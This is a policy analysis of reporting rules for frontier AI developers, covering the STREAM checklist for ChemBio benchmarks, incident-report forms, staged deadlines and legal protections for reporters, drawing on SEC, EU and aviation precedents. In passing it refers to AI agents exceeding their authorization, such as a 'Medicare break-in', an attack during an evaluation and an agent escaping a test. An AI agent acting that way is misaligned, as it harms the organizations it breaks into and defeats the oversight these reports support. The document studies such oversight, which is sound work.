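The state laws list what a transparency report must contain but do not prescribe a form, and system cards vary widely. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for one part of these cards, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

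STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, and a three-page template for developers to fill in. The criteria cover:

- the threat that the test is meant to measure
- the number and type of questions, and how testers grade the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods testers used to get the model's best performance
- the results and their uncertainty
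- human scores, or another point of comparison
- the conclusions, including what evidence would have changed them.

The safeguards criterion exists because a model that refuses dangerous questions looks less capable than it would if someone got around its refusals. Incident forms also need information about safeguards, for a similar reason.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports for three models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

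Taken together, the three reports did better. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. No report met the other seven, even partly. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

A missing detail can make a test result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress in a dangerous skill. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards,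 so this was not concealment. But readers couldn't have known that the easier format might be masking an improvement.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one of the tests. The comparison with experts is far more useful for judging the danger than the comparison with earlier models.

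All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered the objections. Because the reports came before the checklist, the study can't show whether STREAM improves reporting. Testing that would require scoring the 2026 system cards in the same way.

Some omissions are also deliberate. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes publishing high-level findings and public benchmark results, sharing detailed test methods only within trusted networks, and keeping a model's specific weaknesses private. STREAM, by contrast, prefers public detail, but it lets a company leave out sensitive material if the company shows an independent third party the full version and publishes that party's statement.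 This is better than an unexplained gap, as long as the third party has enough time and access to examine what it receives.

### Box-ticking and outdated categories

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. A company could satisfy every criterion by thoroughly describing a badly designed test. A regulator that published the scores would encourage companies to improve their descriptions, which is easier than improving their tests.

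Good descriptions at least let experts see a test's flaws. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that fuller reporting can reveal whether testers used different systems or procedures but can't establish that two tests measure the same ability. Changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter its score, and companies don't always report the setting.

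A standard can also become hard to replace. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common layer for presenting published test results, warns that such a system could crowd out other ways of documenting evidence and lock in one view of what a complete evaluation looks like. The proposed system allows competing definitions, but the paper concedes that this only partly solves the problem.

Open questions do not prevent box-ticking. Sidhu and colleagues warn that they can produce uninformative answers if the form gives too little guidance. The EU's draft high-risk form requests a "comprehensive description" but offers only three prompts, so a company could write two vague sentences and still have filled in every box.

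Fixed categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that if someone had classified incidents by technology before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented, most current incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the list every year would fix that but make old and new figures hard to compare. People also classify the same event differently. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, hosts several classification systems and has not applied any of them to all its cases.

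Their own template, from 2026, shows how quickly this happens. It lists eight intended uses for an AI system, from facial recognition to content generation, but has no box for an agent that writes code or does research on its own. Its seven types of harm also leave out unauthorized access to another organization's computers. The Medicare break-in would probably go under "other" in both lists, and so would many of the incidents that companies disclosed that year.

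### Coded fields with a required narrative

The two weaknesses are a reason to combine coded fields with a narrative in one form. Coded fields let officials count and compare incidents. The narrative records what the codes miss and lets officials reclassify old incidents when they add a category.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template of this kind. For dates and numbers, the reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and so can file early without pretending to be certain. The reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and then lists suspected causes separately, using both tick-boxes and text. This separation helps because an early guess about the cause can influence how the reporter describes the facts.

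The table adds the fields missing from the official forms and shows what OpenAI might have entered for the Medicare break-in.

| Field | Type of answer | Entry for the Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Start of incident | Date, marked known, estimated or unknown | June 19, 2026; known |
| Date the developer found out | Date, marked the same way | August 12, 2026; estimated |
| Model | Name and version | The model running the agent |
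| Setting | Internal use, testing or public release | Internal use |
| Type of event | List, with "other" | Unauthorized access to another organization's system |
| Safeguards | Each marked on, off, failed or unknown | One line each for monitoring and for limits on internet access |
| Logs | Preserved or not | Whether OpenAI kept the agent's full record of actions |
| Narrative | Required text, with prompts | What staff asked the agent to do, what it did in order, what data it reached, and what OpenAI still did not know |

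The crash order suggests that the regulator should always receive the full narrative and that, if it publishes reports, companies should have to justify each passage they want to hide. Otherwise, they could withhold the whole narrative with one claim of confidentiality. California and New York don't publish individual reports, so requiring these justifications would not matter there yet.

Someone also has to read the "other" entries. Once a year, the state office could review them, create a category for any recurring type of event and recode the earlier reports. With a handful of frontier developers filing, this would take a few days at most.

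Software could do some of the coding. Sidhu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which language models suggested likely causes from written incident reports. If that works reliably, companies will have fewer tick-boxes to fill in. But software can't recover a fact that the company left out, such as whether the monitoring was on, so the form would still need specific questions about safeguards, versions and dates.

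## Does letting firms report in stages help?

In the first days after an incident, a company usually knows very little, and some of what it believes is wrong. Staged reporting therefore requires a short notice early and fuller reports as facts become known. Experience with a US rule on cyberattacks suggests that stages work well for facts that take time to establish, such as what data an attacker took. But many companies file a first report with little detail and never add to it, and their early statements can be used against them.

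### The first number is often wrong

In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. That July, the company reported to the US health department that 500 people were affected, a placeholder figure that eventually rose to about 192.7 million. According to BreachRx's *Modern Cyberattacks Create Hundreds of Simultaneous Reporting Obligations* (2026), the company's disclosures ran for more than 17 months. BreachRx sells software for managing such reports, so it has an interest in making reporting look difficult, but the change in the count is not in dispute.

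A regulator that accepted only a complete report would have waited well over a year to learn of an attack that was already disrupting pharmacies. The first report's figure of 500 was nearly 400,000 times too low, but the report was still useful as long as its readers knew that 500 meant "unknown".

### Three European timetables

The EU's Code of Practice sets out stages for reporting AI incidents. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most powerful models, a developer's first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It covers seven of the Code's nine items, leaving the root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses for later. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution,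 though the timetable doesn't define when an incident counts as resolved.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets shorter deadlines for organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, mainly to indicate whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. They must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report one month after that notification.

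DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has the shortest first deadline. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, even if nothing has changed.

| Rule | First notice | Next report | Final report |
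|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | At least every four weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA | 4 hours after classification, 24 hours after awareness at most | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the latest intermediate report |
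| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Optional amendment | None |
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Optional amendment | None |

The California and New York laws require only one report. A developer may amend it but doesn't have to, so a report that was honest but incomplete when filed can stay incomplete.

A required update could matter in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's first public account was incomplete and the fuller one came five weeks later. If OpenAI had given the AI Office its first account by the Code's deadline of July 25, it would have owed an update by August 22. If it had given that account to California instead, no later deadline would have required a correction.

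There is much less evidence on how well the European timetables work. DORA has applied only since January 2025, and most EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. Both laws require authorities to compile anonymized figures on incidents, but not to count how many first notices contained too little information to use or how many files companies never completed, although only the authorities could do so.

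### What US companies filed after cyberattacks

The best available test of staged reporting is a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted for investors in July 2023. It requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an attack is material. If it doesn't yet know some of the required facts, it must say so in the filing and add them in an amendment within four business days of learning them. Follow-up reports are also compulsory in Europe.

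Companies make these disclosures on Form 8-K, which they use for important news between their regular financial reports. Item 1.05 is for material cyberattacks, and Item 8.01 is for other events a company chooses to announce.

Companies reported quickly. The law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) examined the first 26 companies to file under Item 1.05. The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the attack, and nearly half filed within four. The rule didn't require such speed, because the deadline runs from when a company decides the attack is material, which can come after detection. Debevoise advised its clients to be careful about rushing.

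The first filings contained little. The table shows how much companies added when they amended them.

| What the company disclosed | In the first filing | After amendments |
|---|---|---|
| A material impact on the business | 7 of 26 | 9 of 26 |
| The kind of data that attackers took or targeted | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The second row covers only the 20 companies that reported data access or loss, and it is the strongest evidence for reporting in stages. These companies needed time to find out which files the attackers had reached, and most later reported the answer.

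Amendments did little to clarify the impact on the business. Seventeen companies never named a material impact, although the rule applies only to material attacks. Many of them probably had none to report and filed as a precaution. Half of the 26 never filed an amendment. Some of those first reports may have been complete, but outsiders can't tell a finished report from an abandoned one, because the SEC's rule doesn't require a closing statement. The final report in the European timetables would fix this.

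Other counts are similar. The law firm Paul Hastings (2024) reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies up to October 2024. According to *Cyber Disclosure* (2024), a summary on the legal website TheCorporateCounsel.net, fewer than 10% described a material impact and 42% of the companies provided an update. That share is probably lower than Debevoise's because Paul Hastings seems to have included voluntary filings. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported quickly but gave no more than "the bare minimum" of detail.

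A few early statements were wrong. One company blamed a foreign government for the attack on it, then amended its filing to name a criminal group. Misidentifying the attacker would be a serious mistake in a report to an AI regulator too, since officials would respond very differently to espionage than to theft for profit. But the amendment corrected the error, as it was meant to under the rule.

### The SEC staff's correction

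In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, tried to stop companies from filing precautionary reports under Item 1.05. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), he asked them to keep that item for attacks they had found to be material and to use Item 8.01 for all others, so that investors would not mistake minor attacks for serious ones. He added that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure, and that a company sure that an attack was material should still file under Item 1.05 before it knew the full impact.

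Companies followed the advice. Debevoise counted 17 companies reporting under Item 1.05 before the statement and nine in the rest of 2024, while the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. In total, companies disclosed about five attacks a month both before and after, so the statement mostly moved reports from one category to the other.

The Item 1.05 filings became more useful. Only two of the 17 earlier companies named a material impact in their first filing, compared with five of the nine later ones. Much of that improvement came from companies with minor attacks no longer filing under Item 1.05. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings also gave more detail about the affected systems and data, especially under Item 1.05.

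The drawback was that the early stage became optional. By May 2026, 50 companies had filed under Item 8.01 and 29 under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which summarizes a later Debevoise count. Only a few of the 50 went on to report a material attack. The other attacks may have been minor, or the companies may have judged materiality in their own favor. We can't tell which from the filings.

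An AI regulator could require early notice and still keep the clear labels. A developer that suspected a critical safety incident would have to report it as "suspected", then confirm or withdraw the report by a fixed date. Officials would know how seriously to take each report. The state office could also learn from withdrawn reports which of its definitions were confusing people.

### Can early statements hurt the company?

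Banks and brokers want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association SIFMA and four banking groups, argues that the rule makes companies "lock in" public statements before the facts are clear. Shareholders' lawyers can then quote those statements in lawsuits, and insurers can use them to deny coverage. Criminals have also threatened to report victims to the SEC unless the victims pay a ransom. If the SEC keeps the rule, the groups want explicit legal protection for forward-looking statements about a cyberattack's scope, impact and repair.

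The groups are an interested party, and their letter doesn't give the number of lawsuits or denied claims. But they are right that a company that expects lawyers to read its first report will write as little as possible, which is consistent with the early filings.

These groups object mostly to public disclosure. They speak well of confidential reports to regulators, which they say help agencies coordinate a defence. The incident reports that AI developers send to California, New York and the EU's AI Office are not public, so plaintiffs can't just download them. The reports can still become evidence when a state itself sues, as California has sued OpenAI.

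The SEC penalized Flagstar, an American bank, over what it told investors about a cyberattack in January 2021. The bank said it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account details. It corrected the filing about two weeks later, and in December 2024 it agreed to pay $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case predates Item 1.05, and by February 2025 the SEC had not brought any enforcement action under the new rule.

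Flagstar was penalized for a statement that contradicted what the bank already knew, which is different from an honest early mistake. But the wording was also ambiguous. "No evidence of access" can mean that investigators looked and found nothing, or that they hadn't looked yet. OpenAI used similar words about patient records when it told the Australian government of the Medicare break-in. Companies should have to answer "yes", "no" or "not yet known" in the first notice.

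### What do the extra deadlines cost?

Reporting in stages adds work. If an AI incident took 26 weeks to resolve, the Code would require the developer to file a first report, six updates and a final report. At CISA's rates of 3 hours for a first cyberattack report and 7.5 for each later one, that comes to 55.5 hours and about $4,800. The Code lets developers add similar incidents to the reports on the first one instead of filing separately for each.

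The larger burden is on engineers' attention in the first few days, when the Code is fairly demanding. A developer whose model has disrupted a power grid has two days to describe the chain of events and recommend what the AI Office should do. It helps that the developer can answer "to the best of its knowledge" and record what it doesn't know, but its lawyers may still spend those two days arguing over the wording of seven answers.

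NIS2's early warning is a better template for the first day, because the organization can write it before it understands the incident. An equivalent report for an AI incident would give the developer's name and a contact, the model, the date the developer found out, the type of event, whether it is still going on and whose systems or safety it affects. This would take minutes to write, and the seven items could follow a few days later.

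### Someone has to answer

A short first notice is of little use unless the recipient responds to it. NIS2 requires the national response team or authority to reply, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and to offer guidance if the organization wants it. Under DORA, the supervisor must acknowledge each report and may give feedback. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so its timetable does not require the AI Office to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but need not reply to them. If no reply is required, a prompt notice can sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did.

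The SEC's experience suggests that follow-up questions from a regulator improve reports. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, disclosed a cyberattack in December 2023, saying it did not yet know the full scope. In a letter on January 5, SEC staff asked it to describe the affected operations. On January 18 the company filed an amendment with more about the scope and nature of the attack, although it reported no further material impact. The staff sent 14 such letters between May and July 2024. In one, sent after AT&T disclosed the theft of phone records for nearly all its customers, they asked the company which data the hackers had taken, how long the hackers had access and how many customers were affected.

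A state office could do the same by telephone on the day a notice arrives, and tell the developer which logs to keep, since later reports would have nothing to add to the first without them. The Code's drafters noted that information about an incident is often scattered and that developers may have overwritten it by the time they notice anything, so the Code requires signatories to document relevant information in advance and keep it for at least five years.

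Penalties should also depend on the stage. A developer should face no penalty for an honest error in a first notice if it corrects the error once it discovers it, but it should be fined for missing an update or final report. Existing laws partly do this. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not in itself increase the organization's liability. Signatories to the Code agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Code is voluntary and would not bind a court in California.

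### Stages for capability reports

Capability reports have a similar timing problem. A developer can't fully describe a model's abilities until it has trained and tested the model, but by release its own staff may have used the model for months. Under staged reporting, the developer would send officials a little information at the start of a large training run, more before its staff start using the model, and the rest at release.

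| Stage | What the developer can honestly report | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Planned computing, security for the weights, expected abilities | EU notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold |
| Before internal use | Early test results, who will use the model, what it can access | State summaries of internal-use risk, which can arrive months after use begins |
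| Release | Full test results and safeguards | State transparency reports; EU Model Reports |
| After release | New abilities, changes in safeguards, lessons from incidents | Updated EU Model Reports |

Europe already has most of the first stage. A signatory to the Code must approve its safety framework within four weeks of sending the threshold notice and at least two weeks before release. The framework must include estimates of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. These estimates can be ranges or probabilities. They take little work to produce, and they would let the AI Office hire or borrow the right experts before the model exists. The Code also treats information about future plans as subject to change, so a wrong forecast shouldn't count against the developer.

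The American state laws have nothing comparable, and the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for advance lists of training runs lapsed. The notice should be confidential because such a list would be commercially valuable, and short because computing power is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Officials would use it mainly to learn when to expect a new model and whom to call.

The middle stage is the most valuable, because many of the incidents of 2026 involved agents that companies were testing or using internally. It is also the hardest to define. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a notice tied to ordinary staff use might have come too late. A better trigger would be the first time a developer gives a new model tools that can reach outside its test environment. The Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, which a company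 may set based on computing used, stage of development or the model's access to users and tools, but it doesn't require the company to send in the results each time. A one-page summary at the trigger point for outside access would add little work, since the tests would already exist.

After sending a notice of this kind, the developer could carry on without waiting for permission or a reply, so the main drawbacks would be the work of writing it and the risk of a leak. Officials would have to decide quickly whether anything in the notice justified a question.

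Staging can also make information arrive later. The Code lets a developer send its Model Report up to 15 business days after putting a model on the market, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the company's reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risks, so the detailed evidence can arrive when customers are already using the model. The delay is reasonable for a small update to a model the AI Office knows well, but when a model has just reached a new risk tier, the Office should have the test results before release.

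## Does protecting reporters from punishment or publicity bring in more reports?

Legal protection seems to bring in more reports from individual staff, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. There is less evidence that it does so for companies. Protecting a company also has a bigger downside for the public, because the company can usually fix the problem it is reporting.

### Four kinds of protection

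Confidentiality keeps a report, or the reporter's name, from the public. An evidence bar stops the authorities from using the report against the person who filed it, though they can still prove the same facts with other evidence. Penalty relief reduces or cancels the punishment for the event itself. A separate receiver is an organization that collects reports but has no power to punish, which makes the other promises easier to believe.

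The first three reduce *s*, the loss that follows disclosure in the reporting inequality. In the earlier example, an incident cost a company $20 million once it became known, filing cost $0.1 million and the penalty for concealment was $1 million. Suppose the $20 million consists of $10 million in lost customers and bad publicity, $6 million in lawsuits and $4 million in government fines. The table assumes that each protection works perfectly and that only companies that report receive it.

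| Protection | Loss after reporting, in millions | Company reports if chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | 95.7% |
| Penalty relief (no fines) | $16 | 76.7% |
| Evidence bar (no lawsuits) | $14 | 67.1% |
| Confidentiality (no bad publicity) | $10 | 48.1% |
| All three | $0 | 0.5% |

No single protection would persuade a company to report an incident it expected to hide successfully, but the protections combined would, even if the chance of exposure were only 1 in 200. About the same chance would be enough to persuade smaller frontier developers, which face no fine for staying silent.

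Protections are incomplete in practice because confidential reports can leak and regulators can't order customers to stay. If the protections removed 90% of the loss instead of all of it, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 10%, so reporters have good reason to study the exceptions.

### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

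The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a programme to collect reports of such near misses, which opened in April 1976. The FAA recognized that pilots would not trust an agency that could also punish them, so it asked NASA to run the programme, as *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The article is from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

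Anyone can file a report with NASA. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, and private pilots sent 1,418. Most of the rest came from flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA removes reporters' names from safety reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, they can contact the reporter with questions, and NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. Staff also delete other details that could identify the people involved. Many analysts are retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, and none may have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline, according to NASA.

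The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement. It can still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller, and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
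- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped receipt therefore works as insurance. A pilot who may have broken a rule loses nothing by filing a report and might keep their licence because of it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

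NASA now typically receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. These figures can't show how many reports the protection brought in, because the system has offered it from the start.

Some people probably file mainly for the protection, which leaves NASA with more reports to read. It has issued about 8,150 safety alerts, or one for every 280 reports. It also has to read the reports that don't lead to alerts, though it uses those for research and a public database.

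### Denmark before and after protection

Denmark, unlike the United States, allows a comparison of reporting before and after a change in publicity. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. Christensen mentions no change in penalties at that time, so the drop is fairly good evidence that publicity alone can deter people from reporting.

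Parliament then voted unanimously for a new system, which started in August 2001. Under the rules described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers and others with aviation licences must report defined events and can be fined if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a report is an offence.

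If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe only if he or she has reported it too. Neither can count on the other to keep quiet, so the chance of exposure rises along with the reward for reporting, which makes silence especially risky.

Danish air traffic controllers filed more reports in the first year of the new system, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, the fairest comparison, rose from 15 the year before to between 40 and 50. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but the new rules also required reports of equipment failures, departures from procedure and other events that controllers had rarely reported before.

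That is still about three times as many. Pilots' reports increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase lasted, with the regulator receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

Protection can't explain all of the increase in reports, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. The air traffic control company, Naviair, also wrote to every controller, held briefings to answer their worries about confidentiality, and set up a department of investigators who told reporters what they had found. A protected but optional system might have brought in fewer reports. Danish reports went to the regulator, so a separate body to receive reports may not be essential if the law punishes officials who break their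 promise of confidentiality.

The reports were also useful because they showed that aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly on leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, these events in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, while overall reporting held steady.

### Companies that disclosed their own violations

American regulators offer companies similar protection for reporting, but with stricter conditions. According to the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), the agency forgoes enforcement when an organization finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. The EPA also has a permanent policy of this kind, separate from its 1991 amnesty for chemical companies. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment* explains that since 1995 the EPA has reduced or cancelled civil penalties for violations that a facility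 finds through a documented audit, discloses, and fixes within 60 days.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the business scholar Michael Toffel and the legal scholar Jodi Short studied companies that used the EPA policy. They found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better with environmental rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggest this was justified.

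An earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008), examined facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. It found strong evidence of fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution only at facilities that already had clean records. Those with worse records showed no such improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. Self-reporting seems to predict a company's future conduct only when its past conduct has been good.

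The study can't show that penalty relief caused the improvement, since companies chose whether to take part and the careful ones may have been more likely to do so. It also didn't test whether relief increases the number of disclosures. The Society of Environmental Journalists noted that the policy had attracted "a tiny percentage of companies". Those that took part used it more often for breaches of reporting requirements than for serious emissions.

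Toffel and Short make a theoretical point that complicates the case for generous protection. Reporting shows that a company is careful only if a careless company would find it too burdensome to do the same. If reporting carried no burden or consequences, regulators would receive more reports but learn less about which companies to trust.

### What the AI laws protect

California and New York have adopted confidentiality but few other protections. The table compares their rules for incident reports with those of the two aviation systems.

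| Protection | NASA | Denmark | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Names removed; many anonymized reports public | Reports secret; anonymized summaries public | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
| Evidence bar | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | Yes, with exceptions | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules |
| Penalty relief | Yes, if the reporter meets four conditions | Yes, for most events reported within 72 hours | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules |
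| Separate receiver | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

An early version of SB 53 would have had California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, run the reporting system too, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Office of Emergency Services got that job instead, which only slightly separated the receiver of reports from the enforcer. The act's text on CounselStack lets both offices forward incident reports, which implies that the Attorney General can obtain them.

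New York's rule is more direct. The state's AI office, DIGIT, "shall consider" sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, according to the New York State Senate. Illinois has the least separation, since developers must send every incident report to its Attorney General themselves.

A press release from the California Senate says SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. But a report could still help the state build a case under older laws, such as those on public nuisance and unfair competition, so a developer's lawyers will probably write each report as if the Attorney General were going to read it.

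The emergency office does resemble NASA in one way. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. This could make developers franker with the office, if they believed their reports would stay there.

But NASA also sends warnings to the people who can prevent the next accident. SB 53 doesn't require such warnings, and it doesn't include other developers among those allowed to receive its reports. If two AI companies' agents exploited the same weakness six weeks apart, the second company might be as unaware of the danger as the TWA crew was. California could fix this by having the emergency office send developers short alerts with the reporting company's name removed.

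India has planned a national AI incident database that would not penalize those who report. This could help when the reporter is a small business or a member of the public with little to gain from filing. It would do less for a frontier developer, which worries more about lawsuits and lost customers than about penalties.

Many countries have no penalty for failing to report that they could pair with an offer of protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. The 20 jurisdictions, which include the EU, host no frontier developer.

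### Who pays for the protection?

A company has less reason to prevent incidents if it loses almost nothing by reporting them. In the worked example with a 30% chance of exposure, a company that hides an incident expects to lose $6.3 million. With full protection, it can report the incident and lose only the $0.1 million filing cost.

Kaplow and Shavell's discounted penalty would avoid this. With a $6 million charge, reporting would cost the company $6.1 million in total, so it would still report and have a strong reason to avoid the incident. A regulator could approximate this penalty by reducing fines instead of cancelling them, although it would have to guess the chance of exposure.

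Full protection gives companies a good reason to test for dangers, which the $6 million charge would remove. In the earlier example, a company that never tested for a danger expected to lose $6 million, while one that tests, finds the danger and reports it under full protection loses $0.1 million plus the cost of the test. A regulator that wants companies to search old logs for unnoticed incidents might therefore waive penalties for what they find, but keep them for incidents that the companies' ordinary monitoring should have caught.

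Keeping incident reports out of court can also hurt victims. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a broad bar on evidence would apply mostly to cases in which injured people might need that evidence. NASA's reporting system avoids this problem by excluding accidents. For AI, a narrower bar could cover the report but not the logs and emails behind it. Victims could then still prove their case, but they would first have to learn that an AI system had caused their injury, and they couldn't learn that from a confidential report.

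Confidential reporting also keeps information from the public. Financial firms report failures of AI trading systems to regulators in confidence, and public databases of AI incidents miss these failures because they rely on news stories and volunteers. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose that regulators publish the incidents without dates and with percentages instead of amounts. They tested the idea only on invented data. Without dates, readers also couldn't tell whether a problem was growing.

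Anonymity is harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Removing the name from a report usually hides the pilot because NASA receives 10,000 reports a month. There are only five or ten frontier developers, so a description of how an agent escaped a particular kind of test might identify the company. Published accounts would have to be vaguer than NASA's or appear later, and either would make them less useful.

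Reporters of near misses are the easiest to protect, since nobody has been hurt and there is little to compensate. But neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires near-miss reports, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. A voluntary, protected channel for near misses could run alongside compulsory reporting of serious harm, as NASA's system runs alongside compulsory accident reports. Developers could use it for cases such as the German wiki takeover.

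### Protecting staff and protecting companies

The aviation evidence is mostly about individuals, and its lessons don't transfer easily to companies. A controller may lose a career over a mistake but usually can't redesign the airport or change the staffing. An AI company decides how closely to monitor its agents and when to release a model, so immunity for the company would reduce the pressure on the people who make those decisions.

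GAIN Working Group E rejects a blanket amnesty, even for individuals, as unfair and not credible to staff. It wants organizations to punish recklessness and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. New Zealand's aviation authority believed people were reluctant to report because the law also punished carelessness, and it wanted to raise the threshold for punishment to recklessness.

Companies can adopt this approach without waiting for a law. Alaska Airlines told its staff that it would generally not discipline anyone who reported an error, with exceptions for wilful disregard of safety, repeated errors, crimes, dishonesty and late reports. A similar rule could have helped at OpenAI, where on-call staff received an early alert before the Hugging Face attack and let the evaluation continue. Employees who expect to be fired for a judgement like that have a reason to keep it out of the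 written record, and the company then can't learn why its alerts failed.

Outside testers need protection as well. SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious dangers, but LawAI notes that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. Testers who depend on a developer for access and income could lose both if they go to the authorities.

### What might other developers learn from California's lawsuit?

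The lawsuit is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how it has changed other companies' behaviour. The case supports two conflicting lessons, both of which are inferences.

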